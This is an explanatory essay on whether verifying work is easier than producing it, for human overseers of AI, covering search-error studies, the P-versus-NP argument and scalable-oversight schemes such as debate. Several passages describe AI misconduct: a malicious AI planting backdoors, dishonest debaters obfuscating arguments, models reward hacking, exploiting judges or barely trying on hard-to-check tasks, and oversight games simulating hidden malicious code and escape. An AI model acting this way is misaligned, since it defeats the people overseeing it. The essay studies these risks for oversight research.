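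*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, traces repeated misses to targets that are hard to see. When a display included such a target, people missed a target on both viewings 17.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when every target was easy to see. A second person with normal eyesight is likely to have trouble with the same targets.

A different person can still avoid mistakes that come from the first person's habits or expectations. In the transplant registry, operators caught far fewer errors in data they had typed themselves than in data typed by someone else. The evidence on rare targets is less encouraging. Becker and colleagues note that having two people search reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in one test, two searchers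 who worked together did no better. Working together may be part of the problem, since people who discuss a solution as they check it don't give independent verdicts.

How the readers settle a disagreement also matters. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 students looked for planted errors. Double entry was the most accurate method but still left some errors. In every such case, the student had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by introducing a new error, instead of comparing both with the original sheet. Two readers who disagree about a constraint should likewise go back to the constraint, because they may both end up wrong if they only try to reach agreement.

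Rejecting a solution whenever either of two readers objects increases false alarms. With *f* at 0.5% and 200 constraints, adding the second reader raises the share of correct solutions that draw an objection from 63% to 87%. A majority vote can reduce both false alarms and missed faults, but only if each voter is right more often than not. Amir and colleagues simulated such votes from their participants' answers. Larger groups did steadily better on the loop puzzle, but on the Geography game, groups did best with 12 members and got worse beyond that. Even if everyone who had solved the game accepted the correct move, it would have received only 47% of the votes on average, and a proposal that averages less than half the votes loses more reliably as the group grows. The simulation treated the votes as independent. If most people overlook the same fault, a large group will approve the solution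 almost every time.

Marking every place to check can reduce repeated misses without a second reader. In the 2024 experiments, putting a yellow square around every letter in a display reduced misses, mainly the repeated ones, although people took longer. A yellow dot that jumped around the display didn't help, and neither did a frame that moved across it in a spiral. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) followed up with an eye tracker in *Errors in visual search* and found that the squares helped only with the faintest letters, mostly by getting people to look at places they would otherwise have skipped. A numbered list of constraints with a box to tick beside each one would direct a reviewer's attention in a similar way, but it wouldn't help someone who looks at the right constraint and misjudges it.

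### Checking a machine's work

People may also check less carefully when they trust the source of a solution. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people reviewed images in which a simulated AI model had drawn boxes around the letters it identified as targets. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Many apparently stopped looking closely at the letters inside the boxes. When the model was poor, the people who recognized this searched more thoroughly and caught more of its mistakes. This resembles the effect of rare targets, and the experiment doesn't show whether people checked less because errors were rare or because they trusted the model.

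*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment in which education experts corrected a deliberately wrong score for a piece of student work. The experiment varied only whether the score was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Grading leaves room for opinion, whereas a reviewer who looks up whether a link touches a chosen point has little reason to defer to anybody. Trust in the source could still affect whether the reviewer looks it up.

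Checking a single step in mathematics can take expertise. In *Error Recognition in Calculus Problems*, professors and students judged 68 calculus statements as true or false, and the professors were faster and more accurate. Training should matter less for puzzles, whose rules a beginner can apply as well as an expert can.

*Hard2Verify (2025)* tested how well AI models check advanced mathematics step by step. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, with human annotators' verdicts as the standard. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything. The test also can't measure how often people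 make mistakes when they check such proofs, because it counts the annotators' verdicts as correct.

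## Whether complexity theory supports the claim that checking is easier for people

Most people who failed to find a closed loop through a network could still tell a correct loop from a wrong one. Complexity theory seems to offer a reason to expect the same when people check the work of AI systems. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Problems in NP have answers that a computer can check quickly.
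2. If P and NP differ, no quick method can find the answers to the hardest of those problems.
3. The AI work that people need to oversee resembles those problems.
4. A person can take the place of the computer that does the checking.

If all four premises hold, people can supervise work that they couldn't do themselves. The first is true by definition, and most computer scientists believe the second, that P and NP differ. The other two are about AI systems and people, so no theorem about NP could establish them.

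### Leike's case

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the case that checking is easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The plan was for AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) while people evaluated the results. This saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it.

P versus NP is only one of Leike's reasons for thinking that people find checking work easier than doing it. Spectators can see who is winning a game they couldn't play well, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. These observations don't depend on the argument from complexity theory.

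Leike's figures come from peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement would mean that each committee rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees can also agree because they overlooked the same flaw. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

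The post also lists exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in them, and many poor products are on the market. A malicious AI system that secretly controlled the random numbers used in training could plant a backdoor in a new model, and an evaluator who didn't know the trick would miss it. If a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it.

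Leike later narrowed the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research, in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written at Anthropic, Leike notes that people can still read and understand what AI models produce, and that many current methods will stop working as intended once they can't. Leike also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although they were a focus of the team's scalable oversight research in 2025. In April 2026, Leike added on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

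Leike still expects the plan to work, partly because researchers can measure progress in some areas of alignment. He also thinks alignment researchers should be able to follow the work of an AI system about as good as they are, since the work is in their own field. This second reason has little to do with P and NP, because it relies on overseers who could do the work themselves.

### Programs that halt

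The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the step from NP to problems in general. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth concludes that P ≠ NP tells us only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. (Wentworth puts the chance that P equals NP at 10% to 15%, but the objection doesn't depend on it.)

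Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic will halt only if there is one, and if there is none, the axioms can't prove that there is none.

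Several replies point out that the two tasks are not equivalent, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to deal with any program. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano adds that an overseer doesn't have to check every program. If one is too hard to check, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

Another reply is that the writer should supply evidence that the program stops, along with the program itself. This evidence could be the number of steps the program takes, as Hillel Wayne describes in the newsletter Computer Things. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. This works in principle, but a one-line program can count to 10^100, and nobody could wait for it to finish, so this isn't the quick check that NP requires.

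A third reply is that checking a yes-or-no answer is never harder than working it out if people may choose how to check, because they can ignore the evidence and solve the problem themselves. This is mathematically correct but not much use for oversight, because solving the problem again saves no work and is impossible when the AI system can solve it and the person can't.

Christiano's policy of sending work back is more useful, but the overseer will also turn away good work. In vertex cover, an overseer who insisted on proof would have to reject many covers that are the smallest. They could instead ask for proof of a weaker claim. Suppose a solver submits the cover {A, B, D} for the pentagon, together with the links AB and CD. These links share no corner, so every cover needs at least two corners, one for each link. A cover of three is therefore at most one and a half times as large as necessary.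 On any network, a solver can quickly find a cover and a list of links with no shared corners that together prove the cover is at most twice the smallest size. The proof is easy to check, but a plan that may use twice as many guards as necessary could be poor.

### Flaws that the overseer doesn't notice

An overseer can send back work that is obviously too hard to check, but not work that only seems fine. Wentworth considers the second kind the main danger. In a comment on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth argues that choosing research because it looks promising to a human reviewer also favors research that fools the reviewer.

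Christiano replies that a security flaw can be extremely hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that AI systems could point out such flaws. Debate and similar methods depend on the same idea. Christiano asks for a counterexample in which people struggle to confirm a flaw even after someone has explained it. In a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent, Christiano found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

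Wentworth answers that people would usually fail to recognize such a counterexample, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. Christiano suggests looking for them in areas where the truth eventually becomes known. For instance, if people can't follow the explanation of a security flaw, someone can prove the flaw exists by attacking the program.

Puzzles are another such area, because researchers know the right answers. In the Geography game, only 36% of people who had failed to find the winning move accepted it when they saw it. This doesn't meet Christiano's challenge, since nobody explained the move to them. A full explanation would have to cover every reply the opponent could make, and the number of possible games can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A long plan that must work against an intelligent opponent may be hard to check for the same reason.

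An overseer can fix every flaw that an AI system reports and still not know whether others remain. A known flaw is evidence that a program is bad, but there may be no similar evidence that a program is good. One commenter compares the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to a "no" answer in complexity theory, for which the definition of NP doesn't guarantee a certificate.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegation. How reliable a check must be depends on the job. A delivery company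 can tolerate a reviewer who misses one bad route in ten, but the same miss rate could be disastrous if a single unnoticed fault disabled a safety system.

### Choices with no written test

Wentworth objects to the third premise and argues that most real problems are not in NP. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most household goods, from keyboards to refrigerators, have flaws that their owners never notice but would pay to remove. In a comment on the post, Wentworth imagines choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. Nobody can write down a test that only the best choice would pass. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether it rested on the right assumptions about those values.

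One reply is that this confuses two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is an exact question that a computer could answer given enough time. Choosing a refrigerator isn't hard in that sense, because nobody has written the question down. If somebody had a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, the choice would be easy, because they could score them all and take the best. The reply is right about Wentworth's terminology, but the objection to the third premise still stands. If a task has no exact question, complexity theory can't show whether checking the answer is easier or harder than finding it.

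Another commenter argues that Wentworth attacks the wrong claim. Leike and Christiano claim that checking is *easier* than doing the work oneself, not that it is *easy*. People do overlook flaws in their refrigerators, but hardly anyone who overlooked those flaws could build a better refrigerator from scratch. If checking is merely easier, people gain by delegating, as they do when they buy a refrigerator. But delegating is safe only if they can check the properties that matter most, and Wentworth argues that a single essential property they can't check would be enough to make delegating alignment unsafe.

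Alignment research seems to include both tasks with a clear test, such as proving a theorem or finding a bug, and tasks without one, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It warns that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also treats the difficulty of evaluating such research as a separate problem from the risk of deliberate sabotage.

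A delivery problem can also combine an exact requirement, such as a route shorter than 50 kilometers, with one that may not be exact, such as a route that suits the drivers and customers. The third premise is therefore most plausible for the parts of a job that somebody has already stated as exact problems.

### Human checkers and small puzzles

Even with an exact question, the fourth premise needs evidence about people, because the checker in the definition of NP never skips a constraint or misreads a number. Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a finished Sudoku is trivial. That is true for a computer, but a person has to run 27 small tests to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains all nine digits.

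A person checking a Sudoku grid can overlook some repeated digits and still catch a mistake. If one digit in an otherwise correct grid is wrong, it repeats a digit in its row, its column and its box. A checker who has a 90% chance of noticing each repetition will miss all three only one time in a thousand, if the misses are independent. But a solver who changes one of the printed digits can produce a wrong grid with no repetition in any row, column or box, and a checker who forgets to compare it with the original puzzle will approve it.

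Complexity theory allows checkers to make mistakes, provided the mistakes are random and independent, because a majority vote over repeated checks then makes errors rare. People's mistakes are often not independent, so a majority vote helps less when people do the checking.

The theory also describes how work grows with the size of a puzzle, not how hard a particular ten-item knapsack problem is. Even if P and NP turned out to be the same, checking might still be far easier than solving in practice. A method for vertex cover that took *n*^100 steps would count as quick in the theory, but it would need 10^300 steps for a network of 1,000 points.

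Solving a small puzzle can be only modestly harder than checking a solution to it. A knapsack puzzle with six items has 64 possible packings, so a person could try them all. With 30 items there are over a billion, but checking a proposed packing still takes only two sums of at most 30 numbers each. Most of the puzzles in the experiments on human solvers were closer in size to the six-item puzzle. To measure how the gap between solving and checking grows with size for people, researchers would have to give the same participants both tasks over a range of sizes, as Dry and colleagues did for drawing tours.

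### When drawing a tour is easier than checking it

Checking a tour can be harder for people than drawing one. People can draw a tour through 20 points in under a minute, and its length is typically within about 10% of the shortest possible. How hard a tour is to check depends on what the solver claims about it.

For a person without a calculator or a computer, a check that counts as quick in theory can take longer than drawing a good tour. It is easy to check that the tour visits every point. Checking that it is shorter than a given limit is quick for a computer, but a person has to measure every line with a ruler and add up the lengths. In Dry and colleagues' experiment, people took about three and a half minutes to draw a tour through 120 points. If measuring a line and adding its length takes five seconds, checking that tour against a limit takes ten minutes.

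Confirming that the tour is the shortest possible is much harder, because nobody knows a kind of short proof that works in every case. Confirming that a tour is *nearly* the shortest is hard for the same reason. To show that a tour is at most 10% longer than the shortest, a checker must rule out every tour that it exceeds in length by more than 10%.

Simple methods can prove a weaker claim, that a tour is at most a certain percentage longer than the shortest. In any tour, each point has two lines attached to it, and together they are at least as long as the distances to its two nearest neighbors. Adding up these distances for all the points and halving the total, because each line has two ends, gives a lower limit on the length of any tour. For the rectangle with corners (0,0), (4,0), (4,3) and (0,3) and an inner point at (1,1), this limit is 13.03. The shortest tour has a length of 14.58,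 so the calculation proves only that it is at most 12% too long. Most people could draw that tour in a few seconds, but the calculation takes ten distances and several sums.

This resembles Wentworth's example of programs that halt. A person drawing a tour can rely on habits that usually produce a good one, without proving that it is good. A checker who sees only the finished tour has to establish its quality some other way. They could draw their own tour and compare the two. If theirs is shorter, the submitted tour isn't optimal, but if it is longer, they learn only that the solver did better than they did.

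The comparison isn't entirely fair to checking, because it sets drawing a good tour against proving how good it is. Finding a tour that is certain to be the shortest is also very hard. But people who oversee AI systems often face the same mismatch. An AI system may produce a good plan with methods that work well in practice, and a person may then have to decide whether the plan is good enough to use.

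The reversal matters less if a modest claim is enough for the overseer. A company that wants a route shorter than its current one can measure both routes and doesn't need to know whether an even shorter one exists.

### How AI models compare at solving and checking

AI models can try both solving and checking on far harder problems than people solve in psychology experiments. For the *Hard2Verify* benchmark, released in October 2025, three of that year's leading models wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematically trained annotators judged 58% of the 1,860 steps in these solutions correct.

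The error rates of all 29 models tested as checkers are more informative than the comparison of how well the three models wrote and checked their own steps. GPT-5, the best checker, averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps. The weaker models tended to approve wrong steps as well as correct ones. The published averages imply that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, approved about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, and that Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 98% of the correct steps and 56% of the wrong ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures no longer show what AI can do.

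The pattern is still relevant to the fourth premise. Models that were better at solving such problems also tended to be better at checking them, and the paper suggests that a checker may need some minimum ability to solve. But in the loop puzzle, people who couldn't find a solution could usually check one. The results probably differ because checking a loop takes only simple comparisons, while checking a proof in ordinary mathematical language requires knowing whether a theorem applies or a case is missing. Of these two tasks, only the loop puzzle closely matches the definition of NP.

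The checkers most easily caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. If people are like the models, they will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, even apart from the effect of errors becoming rarer. The score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, rose from 60 to 71 when it reasoned for longer. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments from the same model barely helped, as one would expect if the judgments mostly shared the same mistakes.

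How hard a task is to check may also affect how well AI systems do it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual writing, though this is an impression from using them, not a measurement.

Training may be part of the reason. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers when a program can check them, so models get the most practice on tasks that resemble problems in NP. A program can also do much of the checking on those tasks, so people are needed most for open-ended work, where the argument from complexity theory gives no reason to expect checking to be easier.

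## What debate, critique and decomposition ask of a human judge

A reviewer who receives only a finished answer has to find its faults alone. In several proposals for scalable oversight, AI systems do most of that work and the person answers a much smaller question. How much this helps depends on whether the person has to confirm that a solution is valid, that it is better than another, or that it is the best.

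### Critique

In the simplest scheme, one model produces an answer. A critic, which may be the same model, then names a suspected fault, and a person who sees both decides whether the fault is real. In a puzzle, this is part of checking validity. If the proposed cover of the pentagon is {A, B, C} and the critic names the link DE, the person can see at a glance that neither D nor E is in the set and reject the cover. If the critic had named AB instead, the person could have dismissed the criticism just as quickly.

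*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) defends the idea with the same comparison to P and NP that Jan Leike, a co-author, used elsewhere. In its experiments, a model's critiques helped people find flaws in its own answers. People judged fewer than 15% of the worst models' answers to be beyond criticism, compared with over 30% of the best models' answers. The better models may have made fewer mistakes or less noticeable ones, and these percentages don't show which.

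If the critic names no fault, the person must either check everything or trust the critic. Suppose a cover leaves one of 200 links uncovered, the critic finds such faults 80% of the time, and the person confirms 99% of the real faults it names. Together they catch about 79% of the bad covers. A person who checked all 200 links and had a 90% chance of noticing the uncovered one would do better, but would have to check 200 times as many links.

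More recently, the AI conference AAAI-26 tried out AI reviews of submitted papers alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors. Almost half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, so they don't show how many real faults the AI reviews found.

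Developers can also use critics in training, with an AI model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the model that wrote the answer can also reply to the critic before the judge decides.

### Decomposition

Another approach is to break a large question into small ones that a person can answer, and have a program or a model combine the answers. A person who answers one small question may never see the whole solution. Five people could each check whether one link of the pentagon is covered, and the cover is valid if all five say yes. One more question, about which of two valid covers is smaller, settles which is better. To show by enumeration that a cover of three is the best, people would also have to check each of the ten pairs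 of corners.

Small error rates add up over many questions. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, all *T* answers are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*.

| Number of small questions | All answers right, if 1% are wrong on average | All answers right, if 0.1% are wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

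To have a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 answers right, people would need an error rate of at most about one in 20,000. If three people answered each question and the majority decided, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.03%, but the chance of getting all 1,000 right would still be only 74%.

Whether a single mistake matters depends on how the answers are combined. In checking a puzzle, one mistake can usually change the result. For example, one wrong "no" is enough to reject a valid cover. A majority count can tolerate more mistakes. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, a reader could wrongly count up to 14 of those 60 as negative and still find that the majority favor the drug.

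### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

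Suppose Alice claims that {A, B, C, D} is the smallest cover of the pentagon. Without help, the judge would have to consider 25 smaller sets of corners. Bob replies with {A, B, D}. Now the judge needs only two easy checks, that each of the five links touches one of Bob's corners and that Bob's three corners are fewer than Alice's four. If Bob's cover passes, Alice's claim is false, and the judge doesn't have to check her cover.

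Now suppose Alice claims, correctly, that {A, B, D} is the smallest cover. Bob can only offer a pair such as {A, C}, which the judge rejects because it leaves DE uncovered. Alice wins, but the judge has seen only one of the ten possible pairs fail. On a network of 100 points, Alice might claim that a cover of 50 is the smallest when a cover of 49 exists. If Bob can't find it, the debate looks the same to the judge as it would if Alice were right. The judge learns only that no debater found a smaller cover. How strongly that supports Alice's claim depends on how good Bob is at searching, which the judge can't tell from the debate.

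Irving and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly. Bob then always produces a better cover if there is one, so his silence proves that there isn't. They show that perfect debaters and a judge with limited time can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. This class contains NP and is probably much larger. The judge in the theorem is a program that never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with people an analogy.

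In one of their examples, a short debate settles a question with an enormous number of parts. Alice states how many primes are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, Alice must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

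Debaters can also settle a question about a game by playing it. People were bad at recognizing the winning move in the Geography game, but if two strong players continued from that move, a person would only have to see who got stuck. The result is good evidence about the move only if both play well, because a player can make the right first move and still lose through a later mistake.

For debate to work with real people and AI systems, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They leave it to experiments to show when this is true. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

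### Checking one step of a long argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate for real debaters, who have limited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument that a person could check line by line with enough patience. The other, Bob, names one line as wrong, and the judge checks only that line. If the judge's answers are always correct, an honest debater can win with reasonable computing power, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

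To show that a set of points covers a network with 200 links, Alice could list each link next to a chosen point that touches it. Bob then names one link, and the judge checks only that one. This greatly reduces false alarms, since the judge has only one chance to mistake a covered link for an uncovered one. But the judge still depends on Bob, because an uncovered link that Bob overlooks goes unchecked.

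This kind of debate can therefore settle whether a solution is valid or better than another. It can settle whether a solution is the best only if there is a proof of this short enough to write down, and there may be no such proof for a large network.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the theorem treats the judge's answers as partly random. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to the prediction.

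In this version, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as small changes in people's answers have only a small effect on the conclusion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*, and the number of judgments grows with *K*^2. If shifting the probability of each answer by one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most three points, *K* is about 3. For a checklist on which all 200 answers must be "yes", *K* is about 200, and the theorem saves no human effort.

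Even when the number of judgments doesn't grow, it can be very large. With *K* equal to 1, the protocol in the paper requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Authors often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer. The paper also leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### When nobody can find the flaw

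Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument if the debaters expand only the parts they disagree about, as in the debate about prime numbers. But a dishonest debater can then split a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows this is false but doesn't know which range to challenge. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and Bob soon has to guess. If he ends up at a number that isn't a factor, the judge finds nothing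 wrong, and Alice wins. The paper notes that such arguments also came up in earlier experiments.

The same thing can happen in a debate about the smallest cover. Alice claims that no cover of 49 points exists. She splits this into two claims, that no such cover includes the first point and that no such cover leaves it out. If Bob has found a cover of 49, he can use it to choose which claim to challenge at every split. If he only suspects that one exists, he has to guess each time, and the judge will probably end up looking at a set of points that isn't a cover.

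The 2025 paper proposes *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. At the end, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains if Bob's figure was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other, in proportion to the error.

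Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the overall claim is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing, because she doesn't know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

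Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without using vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, provided that it knows the answers to all the parts and that small changes in their probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is too sensitive to such changes. (The main theorem of an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined this sensitivity. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it.)

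The proof treats the person's final judgment as the truth. It also limits how many parts Alice can use at once, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

Constraint checks are an awkward case for this protocol, because a cover is valid only if every link is covered. Dividing 200 links in half until single links remain takes eight rounds. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/512, on a scale from −1 to 1, which may be hard to use in training. The protocol saves more work when the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without a few of them, like the majority of the 90 drug studies.

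### Experiments with human judges

These theorems assume that people judge the last small question correctly, or at least predictably. In experiments, people have instead read a whole debate and chosen a side.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of a university debate team, as debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but the debaters could show them short excerpts that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other sessions used *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

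Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early for the debaters to answer the judge's final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also studied debates about a text that only the debaters could read. They found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But persuasiveness can do harm when there is no opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

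Two later studies asked people for their opinion before and after the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides, and the judges could ask them questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Across their experiments, 507 participants each judged one debate or consultancy.

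| Experiment | Correct after debate (before) | Correct after consultancy (before) |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% (63%) | 60% (61%) |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% (41%) | 49% (51%) |

All three experiments favor debate, but the judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues chose about half of their judges for a mistaken belief about the general topic, which may explain why the judges started below 50%. The judges' percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterward. The improvement was statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

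The consultancy results show how easily one adviser can mislead a judge. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49% of these sessions.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues regrouped their judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% afterward. Having judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% afterward.

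The way a debater argues can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story they hadn't read. In most debates, one side used a trick such as padding its argument, using jargon or slipping in a fallacy. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model in a preliminary test, so the average doesn't show how well an arbitrary trick would work.

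Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The difference may therefore come from the stories themselves, although Liu and colleagues treat it as an effect of speaking order. If the two groups were about the same size, as planned, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall.

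Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. Looking for such evidence may not be what made them more accurate, since some stories may have had clearer evidence than others. Still, the result fits the design of the 2023 experiment, in which judges could rely on genuine excerpts.

None of these experiments used a combinatorial puzzle. In a debate about a cover, the judge can fully verify Bob's reply by checking the links and counting the points, so skill at arguing should matter much less than it did in the detective stories. But if nobody shows a smaller cover, the judge may have only the debaters' arguments to go on. An experiment could test both situations by giving judges covers that aren't the smallest possible and varying whether the opponent knows a smaller one.

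AI judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also report that training with debate has reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In another study they cite, training with a weaker AI judge made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

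### Stronger systems and weaker overseers

A debate that helps a judge today might not help once the debaters are much more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this with pairs of AI models, one acting as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven.

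The models played four games: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points stronger than the first trusted overseer. The calculation allows for intermediate steps, in which each model that passes oversees a stronger one.

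| Game | Predicted success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

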